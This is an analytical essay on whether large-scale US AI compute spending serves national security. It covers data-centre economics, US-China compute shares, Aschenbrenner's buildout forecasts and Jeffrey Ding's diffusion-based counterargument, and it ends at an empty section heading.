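# The national-security case for large-scale AI compute spending, compared with basic research, energy infrastructure and counter-espionage

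## What is being bought, who pays, and what else the money could do

The national-security case for AI compute spending is the argument that the United States should build far more computing power for AI than any rival, especially China, because the country with the most capable AI will have a military and economic advantage. Compute here means the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. American companies are already buying it so fast that *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, ranks the effort among the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations in history. The dispute is over how much the government should help, and whether its money and attention would protect the country better elsewhere.

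Supporters of the buildout argue that the United States should win the contest by building the most compute. Others think security depends less on who has the most advanced model than on general national strength and how widely the economy and the armed forces use AI. A third group opposes a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, because they think the race would endanger every country that takes part.

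### Inside a frontier data centre

A frontier data centre is a campus of buildings full of AI chips, with fast links that let very many chips work on one problem. Amazon runs chips for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. The campus has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

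The chips at New Carlisle have the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100s. Analysts use the H100, a common AI chip, as a standard unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's to get its "H100-equivalents". The unit is crude because it ignores memory and the links between chips, but nearly every comparison between countries uses it. New Carlisle was once the largest site in the world, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has since overtaken it. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

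Most of the money goes on equipment with a short life rather than on buildings and grid connections, which last for decades. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, and they note that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. A country with a large lead in compute therefore has to keep buying equipment to hold it.

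### What compute does

To train a model, a program processes a very large amount of text and other data, and after each batch it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. In later stages the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run as large as Grok 4's would take about three weeks at a site the size of New Carlisle and seven months at a site a tenth as large. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable at a given time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

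Running a trained model, which developers call inference, also takes compute. Each answer uses chip time, so a developer's stock of chips limits how many users or agents it can serve at once. An AI agent that works for hours on a software task uses far more chip time than a short chat.

Research is the third use, and the least visible from outside. Developers test new methods in experiments, many of which fail, and compute limits how many they can run at once. Models now also do part of the research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that extra compute therefore allows both more experiments and more AI researchers to run them. Parrack also argues that the same chips can supply AI workers to the economy or, if needed, the military, but adds that research parallelises imperfectly, so nine times the compute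 does not make it nine times as fast.

Developers already have enough commercial reason to want more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year.

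The same analysis suggests that the whole buildout should not be treated as a security asset. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems for advertising and social media feeds, models from smaller companies, and image, video or biology models. National totals measure the compute a country could in principle devote to frontier AI, which is much more than its leading developers use for it now.

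### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Chips are only half of the account. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is the product of the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips this year and an efficiency of 1. Over the next year its researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a third of the operations, so its efficiency rises to 3. It also doubles its chips to 200,000. Its effective compute is now 200,000 × 3 = 600,000, six times what it was, with only twice the hardware. If a rival with 50,000 chips learns the same methods through published papers, its own work or theft, its effective compute is 150,000. That is a quarter of the leader's, but more than the leader had a year earlier.

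That sum supports both sides of the debate. A larger stock of chips keeps the leader ahead at any given moment, but as methods spread, others can cheaply reach the leader's old position.

Real gains in efficiency can be large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model that achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), which the report attributes to better selection and cleaning of data. The models may still differ in other abilities, and having fewer parameters does not mean that training took proportionally fewer operations. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference (running a trained model) at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips rather than better methods.

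### The bill

In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the year's spending by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, and the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. The American figure has since risen. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, and the four companies' own forecasts for 2026 now total $720–740 billion.

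Fitzgerald thinks these four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

These totals overstate spending on AI compute in the United States because they cover all capital spending worldwide. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery. Even after a large deduction for this, the sum is several hundred billion dollars a year, and nearly all of it is private.

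The spending is straining the companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald reports that it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Google alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. To sustain their spending, the companies depend on lenders, shareholders or fast-growing revenue, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing quickly after 2026. Supply is also a limit. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

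Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The Chinese state pays a larger share than the US government does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China has provided more than $150 billion in state support for its AI supply chain since 2014, with a further package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024.

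### Who holds the world's compute

Published figures for China's share run from 5% to 18%, mostly because analysts count different things. In the most familiar comparison, from May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to trace chips, gives the United States 72% of all AI compute acquired since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on the same data, says the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. The 18% figure is China's share of the number of chips, and its share of computing power is smaller because those chips are much slower.

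Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute China has, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. That is a tenth of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then, a share that agrees with the customs count and is the best single figure.

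Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. The gap between individual developers is narrower because American compute is split among more companies and uses. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Which ratio matters depends on whether either government could pool its country's chips in an emergency. Chinese models trail American ones by only months on most measures, a much smaller gap than one might expect from either ratio.

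### Public budgets and public levers

Federal budgets for basic research and the electricity grid are small beside these sums. Federal agencies spent roughly $45–50 billion in fiscal year 2023 on basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in view. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend that much in about three weeks at their third-quarter pace. The 2021 infrastructure law gave the Department of Energy's main grid grant programme $10.5 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2026, or about $2 billion a year, though utilities and their customers pay for most of the grid. The government publishes no total for counter-intelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. It discloses only a single figure for the National Intelligence Program, $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, which covers far more than counter-intelligence.

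No one could simply move a few hundred billion dollars of this spending from chips to laboratories. If Amazon built fewer data centres, the savings would go to its shareholders and creditors. The government does control policies that make private building faster, cheaper or more profitable, and several of them barely appear in a budget.

Permits and land are among the strongest forms of government help. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* describes how federal agencies look for government and military sites suited to data centres, clear them for construction in advance, and use the national energy emergency declared by executive order to speed up their power supply. This help costs little money, but it uses up officials' time and political goodwill, and it can put data centres ahead of other users of the same power.

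Tax breaks cost governments more than they seem to, because the money never passes through an appropriation. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie, typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt American data centre, and the federal rule that lets companies deduct equipment costs at once is worth another $61 million. If the state figure scales in proportion, a one-gigawatt campus receives more than $3 billion in state incentives. The whole 100-megawatt project is worth about $10 billion over its life, so the incentives are a modest part of an investor's calculation, and a one-year delay would cost the investor more than both tax breaks combined. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should shorten approvals and keep scarce public funds out of an already lucrative industry. The model rests on assumptions they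 call contestable, but its finding that delay matters more than tax breaks fits how companies behave. They pay heavily for on-site gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

The government can also lend to builders, guarantee their debts or buy computing services itself, but it is unclear whether any of these would lead to building that would not have happened anyway. It can also try to raise US compute relative to China's through export controls, which limit sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and attributes much of Huawei's difficulty in scaling up to the controls. The controls cost the government little, though American chipmakers lose sales.

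### Three tests

Options this different need a common measure, and three tests supply one.

Cost here means public spending, forgone tax revenue and any other resources an option uses, such as electricity, skilled labour or the attention of senior officials. Private spending counts only where public policy causes it.

Speed is the time from a decision to its effect. According to the Carnegie estimate, a typical large American data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, and those chips are due for replacement a few years later. An option that takes fifteen years to work cannot affect a contest that ends in five, though it may still be the better investment.

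The last test is how spending affects the lead, meaning the number of months a rival needs to reach the capability the leader has today. Progress by the leader does not automatically lengthen it. If new data centres bring an American model forward by six months, and a Chinese developer can copy the result so quickly that its own model also arrives six months sooner, the lead is unchanged. Better protection against theft can lengthen the lead without adding to American capability. Those who reject the race altogether would not count a longer lead as a benefit in itself, but many of them still care about its length because it determines how long the leader can work on safety before a rival catches up.

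## The case for winning by building the most compute

The argument for building the most compute has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability of AI grows with the compute that goes into it. (Empirical, with a long record behind it.)
2. AI will soon do much of the work of AI research, so a lead will compound. (Empirical, but a forecast.)
3. The country that leads in AI will gain military and economic dominance. (Empirical, but a forecast without a close precedent.)
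4. An authoritarian winner would be a danger to its own people and to other countries. (Partly empirical, and partly a judgement about which political systems deserve protection.)
5. Therefore the democracies must build more compute than their authoritarian rivals.

The conclusion also relies on an assumption that supporters state less often: that a rival cannot quickly copy what the leader makes.

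A milder version of the case doesn't depend on superintelligence. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees who do mental work. The number of systems a country can run depends on its compute, so with about ten times China's compute, the United States could use about ten times as many in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. On this view, a Chinese model that equals the best American one on a test is less of a threat than it seems, because China can run fewer copies of it. But the advantage depends on American companies finding useful work for that many systems.

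### Aschenbrenner's version

The classic statement of the stronger case is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, might arrive around 2027. A developer with AGI could run a huge number of copies as AI researchers. Aschenbrenner expects these copies to improve AI so fast that it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. A rival that started slightly later would then face a much more capable opponent, so even a short lead matters to him.

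He expects military power to follow because superintelligent scientists could fit a century of weapons development into less than a decade, and robot factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. He compares the resulting advantage to the American edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War and thinks it would be enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival.

Aschenbrenner fears an authoritarian winner mostly because its rule could be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey them. A robot force loyal to one leader would remove the risk of a coup or an uprising, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner wants to protect societies that can discover and correct their mistakes, and does not claim to know which values are right. He cites the Chinese government's mass detention of Uyghurs and suppression of Hong Kong as reasons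 not to trust it with such power.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues share this worry in their Carnegie paper and add two reasons for it. Autocrats who want economic growth have had to rely on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and automation could end that reliance. Authoritarian governments also tend to suppress bad news, which contributed to the Chernobyl disaster and could make accidents with powerful AI more likely.

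Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China was still a serious competitor in AI, though many Americans thought otherwise, because it could build faster than the United States and steal American methods. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He therefore wanted the largest clusters built in America or in closely allied democracies, with gas power and looser permitting rules if necessary, and much tighter security at the laboratories.

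### The forecasts against the record

Aschenbrenner's predictions about data centres are specific enough to check. In one of the essays, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. He then assumes growth of half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2:

H100-equivalents in the largest cluster = 10,000 × 10^(0.5 × years since 2022)

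This gives one million H100-equivalents for 2026, ten million for 2028 and 100 million for 2030. He allows one kilowatt of electricity per H100-equivalent, including cooling, and assumes that a dollar buys about 35% more computing power each year.

The table compares his figures with later ones. The later figures for 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and those for 2028 come from Epoch AI's projections for sites under construction, including its list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Those for 2030 come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which extended the growth observed up to early 2025.

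| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents; tens of billions of dollars; 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.1 million; $35.8 billion; 0.95 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million; hundreds of billions of dollars; 10 GW | Most compute: 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion). Most power: 2.3 GW (Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin) |
| 2030 | 100 million; over $1 trillion; 100 GW | *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: $200 billion; 9 GW |

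The forecast for 2026 was very accurate. New Carlisle now has 1.04 gigawatts of power capacity, slightly more than Colossus 2, but less computing power. The rate of growth also matched the forecast, since a record that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year.

Growth looks likely to slow. Between Colossus 2 in mid-2026 and Hyperion at the start of 2028, compute at the largest site would double about every ten months, and Hyperion would have little more than a third of the compute Aschenbrenner expected for that year. Its power would fall even further short of his forecast, partly because newer chips do more computing per watt than he assumed. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so a company that breaks ground soon could still open a bigger one before the end of 2028.

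Aschenbrenner's 2030 figure of 100 gigawatts for a single cluster now looks far too high. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that all the world's AI data centres together will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by then. Companies are spending more than he predicted, but across many more sites. He guessed that worldwide AI investment would be about $500 billion in 2026, and it is closer to $1 trillion, though the published totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

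He also expected electricity to hold back the buildout more than chips would. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power the company's biggest problem. But the think tank CNAS (2026) quotes C. C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as saying the bottleneck is TSMC's supply of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), not power.

Which of them is right matters for the contest with China, because China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States but makes few advanced chips. A shortage of chips therefore hurts it more than a shortage of power would. So far China has not outbuilt the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

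Aschenbrenner's success in predicting the 2026 figures is good evidence that he understood how companies would respond to better models. It lends little support to the second and third premises, because a data centre can reach a gigawatt on schedule whether or not AI research compounds or brings military dominance. Most of the security case depends on those two premises.

### The Manhattan Project proposal and policy since

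In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended that Congress establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It also recommended multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies they need. The Commission's chapter on AI, *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found that the United States and like-minded countries led in advanced chips. It described China's progress as rapid but mixed, and listed unmanned weapons and military decision-making among the uses of AI China was developing.

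A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would add little to what companies already spend. Aschenbrenner calculates that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, or some $100 billion a year today, while the largest technology companies are spending about 2% of GDP on the buildout. A government programme would change control of the buildout more than spending on it, because officials could pool the companies' chips, impose secrecy and put AI orders ahead of other customers' orders.

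The government has so far chosen to help private companies instead. Besides easing permits and opening federal land, it has invested directly in AI companies, subsidised data centres through the tax code and helped broker sales abroad, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. It has also backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. A diplomatic initiative called Pax Silica aims to secure the AI supply chain together with friendly countries.

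Officials are also seeking closer ties with AI developers. Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told the newsletter *Faster, Please!* in August 2026 that the government had used its contracts to press laboratories into security partnerships and into giving it early access to their models. Fedasiuk already sees something like the joint government-industry project that Aschenbrenner predicted, though no one has declared one.

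### Why governments focus on compute

AI also needs talented researchers and good data, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that compute is the input most open to deliberate policy. A country can amass it quickly, because a data centre is useful as soon as it starts running, whereas training a generation of researchers takes many years. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can count them, locate them and trace them to an owner, which is nearly impossible with data. And chip production depends on very few companies, chiefly Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these firms can affect who gets chips.

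*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes computing power as the main measure of the US-China competition. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Chips are easy to count, but this threefold ratio understates the American lead in computing power. The paper itself warns against measuring whatever is easiest to quantify.

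Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the first benefit of hosting the chips is control. A country that trains and runs its military AI at home does not have to show its data to a foreign provider or fear that the provider will cut it off in a crisis. It can also tax the chips' operators, inspect them and set conditions on what they do.

Hosting compute also gives a country leverage over others. The paper compares a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to a member of the oil exporters' group OPEC. Even a share below 10% could do real harm if the host could credibly take it offline. A country that rents all its compute is less resilient because it can't stockpile AI as it can oil, so it has nothing to fall back on if supply stops.

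Ownership limits all of this, because a Microsoft data centre in Kenya remains largely a foreign operation, and its models would soon fall behind without the owner's updates. The argument is also stronger for countries with little compute than for the United States, which already has most of the world's and is mainly concerned with its position relative to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accordingly want democracies to have a larger share of the buildout, rather than a faster buildout overall. Slowing China's buildout would serve that aim as well as new American data centres would.

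### Selling compute abroad

Fedasiuk extends the argument to markets outside the United States. He divides the contest into four parts: developing the most capable models, getting businesses to use them, spreading them through world markets, and making society resilient to the disruption they cause. His 2026 report *Voltcraft* deals mainly with the third. He argues that although models are becoming cheaper to run, using them on a large scale still takes a great many chips, so the countries that supply the chips will have lasting influence.

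He estimates that the American system makes about 20 times as much compute as China's, and that the ratio could fall to eight by 2028, when China might meet a third of its own demand. Both ratios compare yearly production, so the first is larger than the ratio between the two countries' existing stocks of compute, which is nine or ten to one. Miller (2025) likewise told the Senate that he expected the United States and its suppliers to keep a dramatic lead for several years.

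Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, wants the United States to use those years to export its compute, but not to China. China has captured markets such as solar cells and electric vehicles by subsidising huge volumes and undercutting competitors, and he expects it to attempt the same with AI chips once it can make enough of them. Buyers tend to stay with their first supplier because their engineers learn to program its chips and then build software for them. Chinese hardware could also give Beijing access to other countries' data, as many governments feared with Huawei's 5G equipment.

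This means supplying some foreign customers with chips that Americans also want. Fedasiuk suggests that Singapore's software developers might take priority over some customers in Des Moines. He would prefer American companies to run the foreign data centres and reserve part of their capacity for American work, especially as many Americans now oppose data centres near their homes.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, writes that having chip factories abroad is like having uranium deposits abroad, while having the data centre abroad is like building and storing the nuclear weapons there. CNAS (2025) also warned that undemocratic states with money, energy and few regulations could overtake the United States in compute if Washington set no safeguards. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, proposes a middle course, that Washington treat a large sale of frontier chips less like an ordinary export licence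 and more like an agreement on military bases or nuclear cooperation. When officials considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, they did discuss where the chips would sit, who would operate them and what the buyer would owe in return.

### A lead as a safety margin

Some supporters want a long lead so that the leading country has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expects that nobody will fully know how to control the first superhuman systems, and that the leader may need to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they are safe. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be eighteen months ahead, but he thinks a country with a two-month lead would skip the pause because it would end up four months behind.

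Compute gives the leader another way to be careful, because it can move some of its chips to safety research and keep working with the rest. If the United States has nine times China's compute and gives half of it to safety, the other half is still 4.5 times China's total. The margin is thinner for a single company: a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would have 1.75 times as much left after giving half to safety.

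Aschenbrenner prefers building the most compute to negotiating an early treaty. He expects any early agreement to collapse, because two governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand that whoever broke the agreement first might gain permanent dominance. He would negotiate later, once it was clear that the United States would win. China would then accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. His model is the bargain behind nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

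Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the more modest claim that a clear lead for democracies reduces the pressure to cut corners, and that democracies can stay ahead without a monopoly.

Both versions work only if the leader slows down. A longer lead over China does not ease competition among American companies, and a government that believes each month of lead brings military advantage has a strong reason not to give any up.

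### Attacks on data centres

A large data centre is expensive, easy to find and impossible to move. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Much larger sites are on the way. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate campus in the Emirates will reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s by the start of 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has now.

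Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that a host government could seize a data centre when the race became tense, or get what it wanted just by making clear to the owners that it could. He also thought that governments would be tempted to destroy a rival's clusters before the rival pulled irreversibly ahead. If so, the objection applies well beyond the Gulf, because a more decisive lead in compute would give an opponent more reason to attack the buildings that hold it, including those in the United States. Such attacks would also do more damage as governments came to rely on AI. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) already treats the continuity of compute as a national security priority, because federal agencies and the armed forces are adopting AI so quickly.

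In reply, Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie propose spreading the compute among dependable allies. They would still work with the Gulf states but not rely on them, partly because of the strikes and partly because those states have close ties to China. The Gulf also lacks the electricity to host most of the buildout. It generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun.

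Spreading out the sites may also be getting technically easier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that developers will split training runs across several locations as single sites run short of power. Losing one site would then interrupt a run but not end it, if the developer kept copies of the model elsewhere.

The reply is convincing against a strike on one site or pressure from one host, but less so against an opponent able to hit many sites at once. Carrying it out also takes time. Most of the countries in the Carnegie comparison need two to three years to go from approval to running chips, compared with about 24 months in the United States. In June 2025, as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, the European Commission was collecting expressions of interest in its planned AI "Gigafactories". By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, and the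 Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals.

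## The case for adoption and broad national strength over a frontier race

The case for building the most compute assumes that the country with the most capable AI will quickly gain power from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts this. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained most from major new technologies by adopting them across the whole economy, and that inventing them first mattered much less. This adoption, which Ding calls diffusion, took decades.

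### Ding's theory

A general-purpose technology can change most industries, as the steam engine, electricity and the computer did. Ding told The Wire China that such a technology keeps improving for a long time, has many uses, and delivers its full benefit only when other technologies and working methods change around it. Electric cars don't qualify because they have one main use. AI may transform how companies make cars but gains little from better ones.

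The gains come late because so many other things have to change first. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, trace how long this took in the United States. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in manufacturing in 1899, and the full effect on productivity arrived only in the 1920s.

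Ding argues that no country can keep such a broad technology to itself, because too many firms in too many places are improving it. In this account, rival powers end up with access to similar inventions but differ in how many of their firms use them well. Over decades, the country with wider adoption becomes more productive and can therefore support more military power.

Adoption in turn depends on skills. A country needs many competent engineers to turn new methods into standard practice that less specialised people can follow. In Ding's words, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most." His example from China is Yuan Wenkai, a vocational-school graduate who manages automation at a logistics warehouse.

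Ding argues against leading-sector theory, a standard account of how technology changes the balance of power. In this theory, the country that first dominates a new, fast-growing industry can export the industry's products at monopoly prices until others learn to make them, and it reinvests the profits in further growth. A government that believes this will concentrate on inventing first and on stopping its inventions from leaking abroad. Ding thinks the US and Chinese governments both treat AI this way.

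### The United States and Germany, 1870–1914

The second industrial revolution is a good test of the two theories because they predict different winners. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and leading-sector theorists treat its rise as a model case. American universities were well behind, and Ding says in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, that the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates. Yet the United States, not Germany, replaced Britain as the leading economy.

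Ding's explanation is machine tools, which cut and shape metal and wood. Once they were precise enough, factories could make interchangeable parts, so the owner of a broken musket could replace the part instead of buying a new gun. Manufacturers of sewing machines and bicycles adopted the method, which became known as the American system of manufactures. American firms used machine tools more eagerly and in more industries than European firms did, and the country trained a wider base of mechanical engineers to run them, though American machines were not necessarily more advanced. Ding argues that even in chemicals, the United States gained more than Germany by applying basic processes across many industries.

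Evidence that machine tools had spread just as widely in Germany would count against this account, as would evidence that America's lead came mainly from something else, such as its larger population and home market, which made mass production more profitable. Electricity is an awkward case for Ding. Ding and Dafoe note that German manufacturers adopted electric power about as fast as American ones, with its share of horsepower rising from 20% in 1907 to 76% in 1933. They attribute the remaining productivity gap to German firms' inefficient use of it. Counting motors is therefore not enough to measure adoption, but the theory becomes circular if higher productivity is how we tell that a country has adopted a technology properly.

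Two reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, make a similar point in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. They want him to specify in advance which training systems work, instead of inferring it from which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He replies that the form of training has changed from one industrial revolution to the next, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, while its function of spreading engineering knowledge has stayed the same.

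### Britain, Japan and the evidence across countries

Ding's other two cases follow the same pattern. In the first industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, France produced many of the major breakthroughs, but more people in Britain understood applied mechanics, so cheap iron and mechanisation spread further there. In the late twentieth century, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread more slowly through the rest of the Japanese economy, especially in services. Japan also trained too few software engineers and admitted few from abroad.

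David Kang, another of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, doubts that the Japanese case proves much. Japan's population was far smaller than America's, so it was never likely to match the American economy in total size. China, with about four times the American population, could do so with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that he is comparing productivity as well as size, and that Japan's output per person came close, peaking at about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s. Japan is therefore still a useful test of productivity, but Kang is right about total size, because with half the population Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match the American economy.

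Besides the three cases, Ding tested the link between software training and computer use across a larger group of countries. He also says that signs of adoption, such as the number of books published on a technology, predict long-term productivity growth better than patents and research spending do. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, but its planned economy could not spread the results.

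Daniel Drezner raises the more practical objection that if governments can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, the theory can't tell them what to support. Ding points to early indicators. For example, patents that cite machine learning come from a wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology. This is reasonable evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology. Supporters of compute spending would probably agree, but they disagree with Ding about how quickly AI will take effect.

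### Electricity and military power

Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, apply the theory to war by studying how armed forces adopted electricity. Its many uses included searchlights, telegraphs, radio and firing guns. Electricity also helped factories mass-produce weapons. Britain had 154 aircraft at the start of the First World War, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year.

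Electricity's most important early military effects were in communications, but even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. Others expected more dramatic effects. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch, and magazines predicted destructive rays.

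Adoption was slow as well as hard to predict. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet carried wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network in 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain with Russia. Russia made good electric mines and jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, but its civilian electrical industry was weak. It relied on imported transformers and measuring instruments, which stopped arriving when war broke out in 1914. At Tannenberg that year, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

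Russia was also poorer than Britain, so its failure might have had little to do with electricity in particular. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a technology with few other uses. Russia did much better there. Before the war it had 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its best classes equalled foreign ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Russia depended on Germany for the engines. Ding and Dafoe also accept that one historical case cannot establish a general rule.

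They date the current wave of AI progress from the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they cite some evidence that newer technologies produce benefits sooner. They expect improvements in communications, intelligence and logistics to matter more than autonomous weapons. In that case, access to many AI engineers would matter more to a military than access to a few star researchers.

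### China's other races and the adoption figures

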